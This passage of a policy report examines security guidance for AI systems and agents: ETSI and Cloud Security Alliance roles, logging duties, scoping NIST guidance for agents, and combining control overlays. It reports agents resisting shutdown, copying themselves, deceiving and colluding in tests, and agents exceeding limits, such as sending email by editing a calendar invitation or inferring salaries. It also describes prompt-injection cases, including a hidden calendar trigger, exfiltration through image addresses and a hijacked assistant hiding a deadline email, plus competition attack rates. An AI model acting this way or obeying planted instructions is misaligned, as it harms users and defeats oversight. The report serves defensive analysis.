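The second column matters most. Once a stranger's text reaches the model, the organisation should assume that the stranger may influence everything the model produces. Google's *Focus on Agents* treats two of these handoffs as critical: the point where an application passes its inputs on for processing, and the point where it displays the result. The last row of the table is easy to overlook, although an agent can leak information through the web address of an image in its reply.

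Dividing the system into parts, as the diagram does, cannot separate instructions from data inside the model. Google recommends keeping the system's own instructions clearly apart from other text, but also describes prompt injection as an inherent risk of AI models. The most dependable controls are therefore on the arrows that leave the model, where ordinary software can refuse a request regardless of what the model has read.

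Some attacks also span several requests. Google gives the example of a calendar invitation with a hidden rule to open the user's front door when the user later says an unrelated word. A reviewer who checks one request at a time would miss this attack, so the diagram should include an arrow from stored memory back to the model.

A diagram also becomes inaccurate if the system can change its own connections, as Kilo Code could. CoSAI's principle that nobody should be able to change an agent's permissions through natural-language instructions would prevent the Kilo Code attack. Only people could then add connections, so the organisation could review each one first.

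## How can guidance be divided by role?

Many of the data flows in an AI system run between companies. One firm may train a model, a second build an application around it and a third use the application at work, all on a fourth firm's computers. Each firm can see and change only part of the system, so the same control requires different work from each.

### Following one control through the roles

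Logging means keeping a record of what happens in a system, so that people can notice an attack or investigate it afterwards. After a theft like the earlier one, in which an email assistant forwarded a confidential contract, an investigator would want to know what the email contained, which version of the model read it, what the assistant did next and whether anyone had recently changed its settings. Several parties hold parts of the answer:

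- The model developer records how it trained the model, with what data, and when it released each version. Nobody else can say for certain whether the model changed the week before the theft.
- The application builder writes the system prompt (standing instructions that guide the model) and connects the tools. It needs a record of changes to both, and it has to design the application to log each use of a tool.
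- The operator runs the assistant from day to day. It records who used the assistant and what the assistant did, and checks these records for anything odd.
- The data custodian controls who may use which data. An email assistant's logs contain private correspondence, so the custodian has to decide who can read the logs as well as who can read the mailbox.
- The end user keeps no log but appears in one. Users should know that their employer stores what they type, and they can report a sent message that looks wrong.

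If an auditor asked only whether the companies involved kept logs, all of them could truthfully say yes even though none had recorded the change to the system prompt.

### The UK Code and the ETSI standard

The overlay that NIST plans for AI developers covers only one of these roles. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is broader. The government intended it partly as the starting point for an international standard. ETSI, a European standards body, published a technical specification in April 2025 and a European Standard, EN 304 223, that December. The current text, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

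The Code and the standard each have 13 principles and 72 provisions, the same totals that Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* gave for the April specification. Most provisions name the party that has to act. For a firm that follows either document, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. There are five roles:

- Developers create or adapt an AI model or system.
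- System operators deploy AI in their own infrastructure or, under contract, for somebody else.
- Data custodians control permissions for the data that an AI system uses, look after its integrity or set policies for its use.
- End-users are the employees and consumers who use the system.
- Affected entities are people and technologies that may never interact with the system at all.

An organisation can have several roles. A manufacturer that trains and runs a maintenance model on its own repair records is a developer, a system operator and a data custodian.

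ETSI kept most of the UK definitions but added ongoing maintenance to the operator's role. It also related the roles to those in the EU's AI Act, under which a developer can be a "provider" and an operator can be a "deployer", or a provider if it changes the system. This helps a compliance team see which of the Act's roles may apply to it but doesn't establish compliance. The Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no EU directive or regulation that the standard supports.

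For logging, the standard divides the work like this:

| Role | Task | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Keep an audit trail for models, datasets and prompts | Shall |
| Developer | Log changes to system prompts and other settings | Should |
| Developer | Let operators and end-users see that log of changes | Can |
| System operator | Log system and user actions | Shall |
| System operator | Analyse the logs for anomalies and security breaches | Should |

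An operator could meet its only logging requirement by storing records that nobody reads. If a contract went missing, the operator could ask the developer for the log of prompt changes, but the standard would give it no right to that log. A buyer who wants to be able to investigate incidents should therefore turn the "should" and "can" rows into contract terms.

The standard also has no separate role for application builders. It counts both the company that trained the assistant's model and the firm that built the application as developers, although their logs differ. The model company has the training datasets and the application firm has the system prompt, so neither can produce the whole audit trail alone, and each might assume that the other's logs are sufficient.

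Each principle except the tenth has a line naming the roles it "primarily applies to", but these lines are not a reliable guide to who has duties. Principle 7, on supply chains, names data custodians, but none of its six provisions gives them a duty. Principle 5, on protecting assets, does not name end-users, but it contains the only provision that gives them a duty, which is to protect sensitive data such as training data. Most users of an email assistant, for example, will never have access to its training data. ETSI explains that the end-user role exists mainly because other parties have to inform and protect end-users.

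The UK government's Code has a table, which ETSI left out, showing which roles typical organisations are likely to have. For example, a firm that only uses third-party AI components is probably a system operator. The table would save many readers some work, but one row contradicts the definitions. It lists an organisation that creates AI for its own use as a developer, although the definitions make it both a developer and a system operator. A firm that relied on that row could overlook the requirement to log user actions.

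### The AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance, a US non-profit, divides the supply chain more finely. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) counts 247 control objectives in 18 domains, up from the 243 announced for the first version (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025). Some pages about the matrix still give the earlier figure, so a firm that receives a supplier's completed assessment should check which version the supplier used.

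The AI Controls Matrix (AICM) defines five roles, all for organisations. Model providers develop, train and distribute models, and cloud service providers supply the infrastructure. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) covers companies that build applications for end users on top of models. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* (2026) covers companies whose platforms connect and govern models within a business. AI customers use what the others supply and are responsible for controls inside their own organisations.

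A column in the AI Controls Matrix spreadsheet shows who typically owns each control. Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix* explains that some controls belong to a single party, such as the model provider, while others are shared, much as cloud companies and their customers share responsibility for security. Bregkou advises organisations to list their AI systems and then select controls that fit those systems and the organisation's role.

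The logging advice shows what separate editions can add. Control LOG-09 in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) covers detailed records of training, changes to training settings and changes to code. It also advises model providers to share relevant logs, such as model versions and deployment times, with the organisations that use their models. This goes further than ETSI, which makes access to a log of changes optional, although the parties still have to agree how to share the logs. Model providers should also keep one customer's prompts out of another's logs, and need explicit consent before they use unsanitised log data to improve a model.

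The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) focuses on use. Under LOG-15 and LOG-16, a customer logs the model's inputs and outputs and periodically reviews the input logs for unauthorised behaviour. This fills the gap in the ETSI standard, which only recommends reading the logs.

The customer edition handles the model itself well. It marks eight of the first nine controls in the model security domain "Not Applicable", so a buyer can skip them, because a customer doesn't train the model or hold its files. The exception is MDS-08, on checking that nobody has altered a model. The customer has to demand evidence of such checks from the application provider rather than assume they were done.

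Other parts are hardly scoped at all. For many controls, the Cloud Security Alliance repeats the same paragraphs, labelled "All Actors", in its editions for different roles. LOG-13, for example, covers using smart badges or biometrics to monitor entry to buildings that house AI equipment. A model provider with its own data centre can use this advice, but an AI customer that rents everything gets the same text, with no suggestion to ask its supplier for evidence instead. Readers can reasonably start with the paragraphs written for their own role and treat the shared ones as background.

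The Alliance wrote the matrix for generative AI, so it is harder to apply to predictive systems than the ETSI standard, which covers AI systems in general. The matrix also has no role for data custodians or individual users. But it separates model providers from application providers, which is an advantage over the ETSI scheme. Neither list includes AI agents as a role, so the organisations that build and run an agent remain responsible for the authority they delegate to it.

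The Alliance also offers buyers a way to check suppliers. A supplier can answer a 320-question questionnaire and publish the result in a registry, or go further and have an outside auditor certify it. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* advises auditors to confirm that a customer does not rely solely on its providers' audits, and to check how the customer has configured the service. Even a well-secured assistant could leak files if the customer gave it access to every folder.

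### Building on a rented model

Suppose a software firm builds an email assistant on a language model from an AI company. The model runs on a cloud company's servers, and an accountancy practice subscribes to the finished assistant. The two frameworks would probably assign the roles as follows:

| Party | ETSI role | Cloud Security Alliance role |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | Developer | Model provider |
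| Cloud company | Unclear, possibly system operator | Cloud service provider |
| Software firm | Developer and system operator | Application provider |
| Accountancy practice | System operator | AI customer |
| Accountant | End-user | None |
| Client who emails the practice | Affected entity, on a generous reading | None |

The AI company is clearly responsible for protecting the model's weights. ETSI requires developers to put proportionate protections in place for confidential weights, and here only the AI company can decide who may open them. Because the files are on a cloud company's servers, the AI company has to cover part of this protection in its contract with that company. ETSI recommends such terms but does not require them.

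Ownership of the weights does not depend on where the model runs. NVIDIA's *Primary Roles* describes an arrangement in which the model runs in an environment the customer controls, but the model provider still protects the weights. The customer decides what data enters the service and what the operator may log, and another supplier provides the software that checks the environment and releases the keys. If the accountancy practice chose this arrangement, it would gain control over its clients' data but could not inspect the model.

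ETSI requires developers that offer outsiders a programming interface to protect it, for example with rate limits, but in practice both the AI company and the software firm have to limit queries. The AI company can cap the software firm's total requests, but it may see them all as coming from one customer. The software firm can tell when a single accountant's account has sent thousands of requests overnight.

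Responsibility for prompt injection is shared. ETSI requires developers to tell operators about threats they cannot resolve, and operators to pass the warning on to end-users. The AI company might therefore warn the software firm that hidden instructions can still mislead its model. The software firm could then add a screen on which the user approves each outgoing message, but the practice might be able to switch that screen off to save time. The accountants would then be no safer than before, even though each company had done something. The contract should state who may disable the approval and who bears the risk afterwards.

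The job of checking that nobody has altered the model is harder to share. ETSI requires developers to publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file, for any model component they make available to others. Anybody who has the file can recalculate the code and compare the two. The Alliance advises application providers to make similar comparisons, but this software firm can't, because it only sends requests over the internet and never receives the file. It has to ask the AI company for evidence, just as the practice has to ask the software firm.

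The cloud company's security duties depend on what its customer has bought. Microsoft, which sells cloud services itself, divides the duties differently for finished software, a platform and basic infrastructure. If the AI company rents only computers and storage, it has to secure most of the software that runs the model. It should settle the division of duties before an attack, because hosting a model in the cloud doesn't by itself determine who installs security updates.

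Some work, such as leading an incident investigation, is not reliably assigned to anyone. If the assistant forwards a confidential contract, the practice has the original email, the software firm has the prompt and the record of the tool's actions, the AI company knows which version of the model answered, and the cloud company has the network logs. ETSI requires developers and operators to have incident plans but does not specify whose plan takes precedence or who combines the evidence. The Alliance encourages every party to share logs but does not put anyone in charge. MeriTalk reported that participants at the NIST workshop on AI incidents wanted clear responsibilities across vendors and partners, and access to useful evidence. Until guidance covers both, the companies could name a lead investigator in their contracts and set a deadline for handing over logs.

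Buying the assistant through a reseller would create another gap, because a warning from the software firm might reach the reseller but not the practice. The UK government says its AI Code is unlikely to cover companies that sell models or components but do not develop or deploy them. Other UK codes probably apply to the reseller, but the practice should still ask to receive security notices directly.

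### People outside the named audience

The practice's clients never chose to use the assistant, yet it reads their emails and stores parts of them in logs. ETSI requires operators to tell end-users how a system will use their data, but this requirement does not cover people who only write to an end-user. Data protection law may require the practice to tell its clients anyway. The Alliance's advice to remove personal details from logs would also protect clients, although its matrix has no role for them.

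ETSI does include affected entities, but it oddly defines them as individuals and technologies that are "not directly affected by AI systems or decisions based on the output". Read literally, this excludes a job applicant rejected by a recruitment model, since the decision affects that person directly. The definition is presumably meant to cover people who are affected by a system but do not use it. ETSI copied the wording unchanged from the UK Code.

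The standard has only one provision about helping these people. It recommends that developers and operators support end-users and affected entities during and after a security incident, and that they set out the process in contracts agreed with end-users. A client whose tax records leaked would have no say in that contract and might never see it. If ETSI wants the provision to help outsiders, it should at least recommend a public contact point.

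The same question has come up over US guidance on AI agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026) is primarily for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision, though the agencies say it may also apply to those who deploy such agents. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) objects that this leaves out third parties an agent might affect. Parnes is co-founder and chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security vendor, and such companies may gain business if more organisations decide they need to prepare for incidents.

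The criticism is right about the audience. The agencies did consider outsiders, since one of the ten practices concerns coordination with affected parties. However, the document treats them as people the reader should deal with and gives them no instructions of their own.

It makes sense to write for the organisations that run the agents, since only they can change how an agent works or stop it. A company harmed by another organisation's agent can also use general guidance on security incidents, much of which applies whether a person or an agent caused the damage. But the company may not know that an agent was involved, which developer to contact or what evidence that developer will need. Advice added to a document for developers would not reach the company, because it has no reason to read about training agents. A short companion document for affected organisations would serve it better,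 particularly if the agencies published it alongside their general advice on incidents.

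## How should guidance for AI agents be scoped?

The word "agent" covers too many systems for one set of controls to fit them all. It applies both to a system that works on a long task with little supervision and to an assistant that sorts one person's email. Anthropic (2026), which sells agents built on its Claude models, told the US government that the term has no settled definition. It argues that different controls make sense for different kinds of agent, such as those that browse the web, write code on a developer's computer or coordinate several pieces of work at once.

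### What makes one agent riskier than another

Anthropic describes an agent as four layers: the model, the tools it can use, the harness and the environment. The harness is software that runs the model in a loop and passes its requests to the tools, and the environment limits what the agent can reach. The same attack could fool the same model in two agents but do much less damage in the one with the stricter environment. Five variables account for most of the difference in risk between agents.

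An agent's tools and permissions limit how much damage it can do. Anthropic points out that an agent that needs to read email may not need to read all of it, and that an agent that makes payments need not be able to pay just anyone. Where a tool runs also matters, because a user can inspect a locally installed tool and keep the same version, but the operator of a remote tool can change it after the user has approved it.

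The more untrusted content an agent reads, the more easily an outsider can influence it, because every tool that returns outside text gives an attacker another place to hide instructions. Anthropic considered the open web so hostile that it first released its browsing agent to only about 1,000 subscribers.

Autonomy is how much an agent does before a person checks its work. Asking for more approvals does not always make an agent safer, because people who see hundreds of requests tend to start clicking through them. Anthropic found that new and experienced users supervised its coding agent differently. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupted the agent more often.

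Persistence means an agent keeps information from one session to the next, so it can keep acting on a false statement it saved long after the original email or web page is gone. An attacker may have planted the statement, or the agent may have recorded its own mistaken guess. Checks on incoming text are little help by then, because the text arrived weeks earlier.

The number of agents matters because one agent may trust another's report more than it would trust a web page. An attacker who controls a junior agent could exploit that trust to influence the agent that directs it. It can also be unclear which permissions an agent passes on when it delegates a task. However, using several agents can reduce risk. For example, one agent could read web pages with no other tools and pass only prices and dates to a second agent that can place orders.

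### Three agents compared

These variables lead to quite different priorities for a read-only research agent, a coding agent and an agent that can make payments:

| | Research agent | Coding agent | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can change | Only its own notes | Files, and perhaps running software | Account balances |
| Untrusted content it reads | Web pages | Shared code, comments and documentation | Invoices and emails |
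| Serious result of an attack | Leaked private information | A hidden weakness in the company's software | Money sent to a criminal |
| Chance of undoing the harm | Poor after a leak | Good before release | Often poor |
| Most useful controls | Limits on private files and outgoing connections | Isolation, and review before release | Approved payees, spending limits and confirmation |

The research agent is nearly harmless if it has no private information. But if it can read both a company's files and the web, it could leak a secret without changing any files. A malicious page could contain instructions to put a confidential figure in a web address and open it, which would send the figure to whoever runs the site.

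"Coding agent" is a broad category. Anthropic says a coding assistant confined to a sandbox (an isolated environment) needs fewer safeguards than an agent that can change live systems. A product can also move between the columns of the table. For example, Anthropic's Claude Code has a mode in which the agent only reads the code and proposes a plan, and it can start editing once the user approves.

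For a payment agent, the most dependable controls are simple rules in ordinary software. If the bank's system refuses any payee who is not on an approved list, an attacker who fools the model still cannot use it to pay an unlisted account. The list would not stop the agent from paying a genuine supplier too much, so the firm also needs a spending limit. Investigators also need to know who authorised what. Andy Kotz of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, summarising comments from two industry coalitions, calls for records that clearly separate what a person intended from what the agent did.

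### The January 2026 request for information

The US government asked the public about these differences on 8 January 2026, through NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus software that gives the model tools to take a range of actions at its own discretion. The request covers only systems whose actions cause lasting changes outside themselves. This excludes ordinary chatbots and probably the read-only research agent, even though it could leak information.

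NIST asked about risks that come from the models inside agents and set aside ordinary software flaws. It named three kinds:

- attacks through training data or through the material a model reads in use
- backdoors that somebody has deliberately placed in a model
- behaviour by an uncompromised model that still threatens the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information

NIST asked five groups of questions, covering threats, security practices, ways of assessing an agent, ways of limiting and monitoring the places where agents act, and wider matters such as research and government policy. Four questions bear directly on scoping. NIST asked how threats vary with a model's capability, tools, hosting and use case, and whether the effectiveness of controls varies in the same way. It also asked what is different about systems with several agents, and how to assess a particular agent,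 given that not every threat applies to every agent.

NIST gave respondents with little time a list of nine questions to answer first. Only the last of those four questions is on the list, so a busy respondent could skip most of what NIST would need to decide how to divide its guidance.

The comment period closed on 9 March. NIST received more than 930 comments, according to Cybersecurity Dive, but far fewer included detailed evidence. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a review for the Technology Policy Institute, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) count just over 80 substantive comments.

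NIST's own analysis, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (AI 800-5; Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, May 2026), reports wide agreement that agents bring new security threats, that security worries are holding back their adoption, and that established security practices still apply but need adapting. Commenters wanted the government to offer implementation guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards. Many of them sell agents or security products, so they had commercial reasons to say that agents need new protection. Their agreement that established practices still apply is more informative, because some of them might have gained from a completely new framework.

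Wallsten and Oh Lam found that the most common position on the form of guidance was to extend existing documents. Amazon, Microsoft and Hitachi, among others, wanted overlays or profiles for agents added to frameworks such as SP 800-53 and the CSF. This is broadly what NIST already plans to do in its overlay series. Cybersecurity Dive reported that industry groups also asked NIST to publish reference implementations (working examples that others can copy) and to map new guidance to its existing publications.

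According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, respondents also largely agreed that indirect prompt injection was the main threat, and several thought that training a model to resist it was not enough. The AI company Perplexity and the security firm CrowdStrike, for example, wanted at least one layer of fixed rules (such as a payee list) outside the model.

### Where respondents disagreed

Respondents disagreed about how detailed the guidance should be and what it should cover. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, warned that "overly prescriptive or blanket regulatory approaches" could hold back useful agents without making anyone safer. NIST's guidance is voluntary, but Wallsten and Oh Lam expect it to become binding in practice, much as commitments under the White House accord could.

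Anthropic also opposes prescriptive technical mandates, arguing that developers are still finding out which designs work. It wants NIST to focus on definitions, measurement and information sharing. Anthropic sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in fewer mandates, but its technical argument is reasonable because a rule written for today's coding agents could easily make no sense for next year's.

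The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, puts much more weight on how models behave. It says tests have already shown advanced AI systems resisting shutdown, copying themselves, deceiving people and colluding, and that security guidance must start from this evidence. The tests show that such behaviour is possible, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens in ordinary use. An organisation with a small email assistant would probably benefit more from restricting what the assistant can send.

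The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for digital identity, wants NIST to pay more attention to how agents prove who they are, use credentials and leave a record of who is responsible for their actions. It blames many of the risks on poor management of trust, such as weak methods for withdrawing an agent's access. Those problems are real, but NIST could end up recommending the foundation's own standards as part of the solution. Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that whichever identity design NIST chooses will become the default, giving the organisation behind it a lasting advantage. Anthropic supports agents identifying themselves to websites, but fears that companies between the agent and the website will use this to block agents or charge for access.

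ACT, an association of app makers, told NIST not to assume that everyone has the resources of a giant cloud company. Scoping guidance by what an agent can do could help small developers, because a firm that kept its agent's permissions narrow would have fewer controls to implement.

### Harm within granted permissions

Anthropic's most distinctive argument is that NIST's threat models leave out an agent that works normally, that nobody has attacked or misused, and that still does harm using only the access it was given. It offers three examples:

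- A user asks an agent to delete "all emails from the last month and all emails from a specific person". The user wants to delete only that person's emails from the last month, but the agent deletes everything in both groups.
- An agent without access to email sends a message anyway, by editing the description of a calendar invitation.
- An agent that is barred from the personnel system works out people's salaries from budgets, offer letters and public information.

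Anthropic traces this omission through several NIST publications. The 2025 taxonomy of attacks leaves out failures caused by design flaws. The draft guidance on misuse, AI 800-1, covers only deliberate misuse, and SP 800-218A covers development but not operation. An early draft of NIST's profile for generative AI mentioned misaligned goals, but NIST removed the wording from the final version. All seven example incidents in the current incident guide begin with the words "an attacker".

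The federal definition of an incident is another difficulty. Anthropic says that it centres on events that endanger information or systems "without lawful authority", whereas the agent in the calendar example had authority to edit the calendar. That is a fair criticism of the part Anthropic relies on, but the definition also includes violations of security policies and acceptable-use rules. An employer that had forbidden the agent to send messages could therefore treat the calendar edit as an incident. Treating the email deletion as one would be harder, since the agent followed a plausible reading of what the user wrote.

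NIST had partly anticipated the argument by including uncompromised models among the three kinds of risk in its request, but it asked about them only as threats to confidentiality, integrity or availability. Anthropic thinks these categories fit badly when the harm comes from an action. For instance, an unwanted message to a customer might reveal no secrets and leave every system working.

One good reason for security guidance to cover such cases is that many of the same controls work whether an attacker or the agent's own reasoning caused an action. In both cases, a payment limit caps the loss and backups restore deleted emails. Another is that people responding to an incident often don't know the cause at first, so they need a procedure that does not depend on finding an attacker. The October 2026 practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA partly meet this need.

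The main argument against treating an agent's mistakes as security incidents is that security teams would become responsible for all of them. They can tell whether an account was allowed to delete a message, but usually not whether the user wanted it deleted. Anthropic concedes that whether something counts as a failure often depends on the user's intent and the setting. Guidance that treated each misunderstanding as a security incident would produce many reports and make serious ones harder to find.

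It is sensible to divide security guidance from safety guidance by whether the agent got round a restriction. The calendar and salary examples belong in security guidance because somebody had decided that the agent should not send messages or see salaries. Security specialists already deal with employees who piece together a secret from documents they are allowed to read. An agent that resists shutdown also belongs in security guidance, because an off switch is a control. The deleted emails belong mainly in safety guidance, which can cover how developers train and test agents to ask when an instruction is unclear. Security guidance should still require the organisation to limit bulk deletion and keep backups, as it would for a careless employee.

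### The agent-hijacking competition

A large public competition offers some evidence on whether different kinds of agent need separate guidance. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition, which the security company Gray Swan ran with support from AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts to hijack 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

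The organisers built 41 scenarios for three kinds of agent. Eighteen were for tool-use agents, which used specialised services for jobs such as shopping, healthcare and home automation. Fifteen were for coding agents, which worked on software, and eight were for computer-use agents, which operated ordinary screens with a mouse and keyboard.

In each scenario, the participant controlled part of one outside source, such as an email or a web page. The participant tried to make the agent take a specified harmful action and, in most cases, hide this from the user. In one scenario, an assistant was asked to check for urgent emails, and a successful attacker made it mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user would have seen a normal reply, so guidance can't rely on users to notice a hijacked agent.

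| Kind of agent | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Tool use | 4.82% |
| Computer use | 3.13% |
| Coding | 2.51% |

Attack success rates varied much more between models than between kinds of agent. Attackers succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, a seventeenfold difference, while the highest rate for a kind of agent was less than twice the lowest. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* emphasises that every model failed at least once. Anthropic proposed the competition and its models did best, but participants saw only anonymised model names, which makes deliberate favouritism less likely.

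The ranking of agent types also changed from model to model. Dziemian and colleagues say tool use was the weakest setting for every model except Claude Opus 4.5, but their figures show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was also an exception, failing in 16.2% of computer-use attempts and 8.9% of tool-use attempts. A firm that assumed its computer-use agent was safer than a tool-use agent could be wrong, depending on the model.

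The study's design may explain part of the gap between agent types. The coding scenarios drew on records of real coding sessions, while many tool-use scenarios had simulated components. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding agents may have resisted better because the material resembled their safety training. Three of the models could not process images, so the computer-use figure covers a different group of models from the other two figures. Participants also chose where to spend their effort.

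The rates do not predict how often attacks succeed in real use. Participants knew more than most attackers would, and the organisers asked suppliers to switch off their additional filters. But attackers had only one turn, so they could not adapt to the agent's reply. The models date from 2025, so their individual scores are less useful for choosing a model now. Even a low rate matters for an agent that faces many attacks, since 1,000 attempts at 0.5% would produce about five successes.

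The results give only weak support for separate guidance by type. Some attacks, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios, which favours a common set of defences. But the most successful strategies tended to differ between the three types, so each type probably needs its own tests. Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs that limit what any agent can do and keep untrusted text from controlling its actions.

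The competition measured how often attacks worked, not how much harm they would do. The tool-use category included both online shopping and healthcare, where the same failure rate could have very different consequences. This is a reason to consider what an agent is permitted to do before considering how it operates.

### Number of agents, autonomy or permissions

NIST's planned overlays separate single agents from groups of agents. Other schemes could sort agents by how independently they work or by what they are able to do:

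| Basis | What it helps an organisation decide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | How to control messages and delegation between agents | Groups together single agents with very different powers |
| Autonomy | When a person has to review or approve an action | Users can change it, and approval can become a habit |
| Permissions | How much damage to prepare for | Agents may find unexpected uses for permitted tools |

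Agents are easy to count in most cases, and groups of agents do need extra controls. *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, says that interaction between agents brings new risks as well as opportunities for defenders. But NIST's single-agent case covers systems as different as an assistant that manages a calendar and an agent that edits a company's software. Separating single-agent from multi-agent systems also does little to indicate overall risk, because a second agent can either spread an attack or help contain one.

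Wallsten and Oh Lam name ServiceNow, Docusign, Intuit and Okta as companies that favoured scoping human oversight by an agent's autonomy and by what is at stake. Docusign gave the example of an agent that renews a $1 million contract without anyone checking. Requiring approval would suit that case but would be excessive for an agent that drafts notes. Autonomy is a less reliable basis for choosing the other controls, because a user can turn on automatic approval in a moment, and the organisation's written assessment would then overstate the level of supervision.

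Permissions are easier to check because an administrator can list them and software can enforce them. Anthropic similarly says that the effort an organisation puts into containing an agent should depend on what the agent can reach. The list has to include indirect routes, since the calendar example shows that permission to edit an invitation can amount to permission to send a message. It should also record combinations of permissions, because reading private files and opening web addresses may each be acceptable alone but together allow a leak.

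Guidance for agents is therefore best scoped first by what an agent can change or disclose, together with the untrusted content it reads. Autonomy can then determine where a person must step in, and agents that keep memories or work in groups can have additional controls. In the expense-claim system described earlier, the agent that reads receipts is exposed to outsiders but does not need to make payments. The agent that pays needs a spending limit and should never read the receipts directly. These two agents need different controls, although NIST's scheme would put both in the same multi-agent case.

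NIST could keep its planned volume on agents, including the single-agent and multi-agent cases, and state beside each control which permissions make it necessary. The agent section of the draft attack taxonomy and OWASP's separate list of agent risks could help NIST match those permissions to attacks. A firm with a read-only agent could then skip the payment controls, and would know to return to them if it gave the agent a company card.

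## Can separate pieces of guidance be combined without gaps or conflicts?

An organisation with several kinds of AI may need to apply several pieces of scoped guidance to the same computers. NIST says each of its overlays will apply controls to the risks of one type of AI. The same control can therefore appear in two overlays with different advice. The outline has only a placeholder for the instructions on using the overlays, so for now each organisation has to work out how to combine them.

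### What combining requires

Readers and their software need to be able to tell when two documents refer to the same safeguard. The control numbers in SP 800-53 make this fairly easy, which is a good reason to write AI guidance as overlays. But a simple search can still miss matches because of small differences in formatting. In the outline's entry for AC-06, NIST writes the attack numbers with a space, as in "NIST AML.011", but omits it in the other entries. Terms are less reliable than numbers because the same term can have different meanings. For example, a CSF profile is a selection of outcomes, but a profile in NIST's machine-readable format is a selection of controls, so baselines and overlays both count as profiles there.

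Authors also need to state their assumptions. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53B) does this well. Its baselines assume that an organisation has the staff and resources to implement them. They do not allow for dishonest insiders, highly capable and persistent attackers, or information that needs special protection by law, and NIST says that organisations facing any of these will probably need more controls. An overlay that builds on a baseline has the same gaps unless its authors fill them. A recruitment firm holds personal data and employs people who could tamper with it, so the firm can't assume that the moderate baseline covers everything except AI.

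NIST also tells organisations that they may borrow as many or as few suggestions from the AI overlays as apply to them. This is sensible for voluntary guidance, but it means that a customer learns very little from a supplier's claim to use the predictive overlay. It also means that NIST can't write one overlay on the assumption that readers have followed all of another. Each organisation should keep a list of the entries it has adopted.

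When two documents include the same control, an organisation using both has to decide whether to keep one version, keep both or write a combined one. In most of its sample entries, NIST has left the requirement unchanged and added only explanatory text, so the organisation can list the requirement once and put both explanations under it.

Overlays that set different values for the same parameter are harder to combine. Taking the stricter value works when they differ on how often to scan for vulnerabilities, but not when they differ on how long a recruitment firm should keep its assistant's logs. Keeping the logs longer helps investigators, while deleting them sooner protects applicants, so neither value is simply stricter.

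Somebody therefore has to weigh the two risks. *Creating Overlays*, a chapter in the superseded fourth revision of SP 800-53, suggested that the authorising official, who formally accepts a system's risks, could do this in coordination with the owners of the business process or the information. In SP 800-53B, NIST lets each overlay's developers decide whether to advise on using several overlays and resolving conflicts between them. It also encourages organisations that often work together to agree on parameter values in advance. A small firm may have no authorising official and get no advice, so it should at least name the person who decides.

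### How OSCAL combines overlays

Software can apply some of these rules if the overlays are in a format it can process, such as NIST's Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL). An OSCAL profile, which NIST's *OSCAL Control Layer* compares to a change list, lists the controls to take from a catalogue and any changes to them, without copying the catalogue itself. NIST already publishes the SP 800-53 baselines in this form. It plans to release the finished AI overlays in several data formats, but the outline does not name them.

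A program turns a profile into a finished list of controls through a process called resolution. NIST's *OSCAL Profile Resolution*, a draft specification, sets out three steps:

1. Import: the program fetches each catalogue or profile that the author has named and selects the controls the author wants. If an import is itself a profile, the program should resolve it before going on.
2. Merge: the program combines the selections and deals with any controls that have the same identifier.
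3. Modify: the program sets parameters and adds or removes text.

The aim is for any two programs to produce the same controls from the same profile.

Suppose a firm wants to combine two overlays that both cover RA-05, the control on vulnerability scanning. One follows NIST's outline and calls for scans at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals the firm chooses. The other is an overlay for cloud services, invented for this example, which calls for a scan every 30 days. The result depends on how the firm writes its own profile:

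| What the firm's profile does | Result for RA-05 |
|---|---|
| Imports both overlays with no merge rule | Two controls with the same identifier, which makes the output invalid |
| Imports the predictive overlay, then the cloud overlay, under the "use-first" rule | Scans at deployment, after significant changes and at intervals the firm chooses |
| Imports the cloud overlay, then the predictive overlay, under the "use-first" rule | Scans every 30 days |
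| Imports RA-05 once, then sets the predictive value followed by the cloud value | Scans every 30 days |
| Imports RA-05 once, then sets a value that the firm has written itself | Scans every 30 days, at deployment and after significant changes |

Order has opposite effects in the merge and modify steps. When merging under "use-first", the program keeps the first version it reads and discards the rest. In the modify step, each new value for a parameter replaces the previous one. The program doesn't check which value is safer, so the firm gets the sensible schedule in the last row only if it writes that schedule itself.

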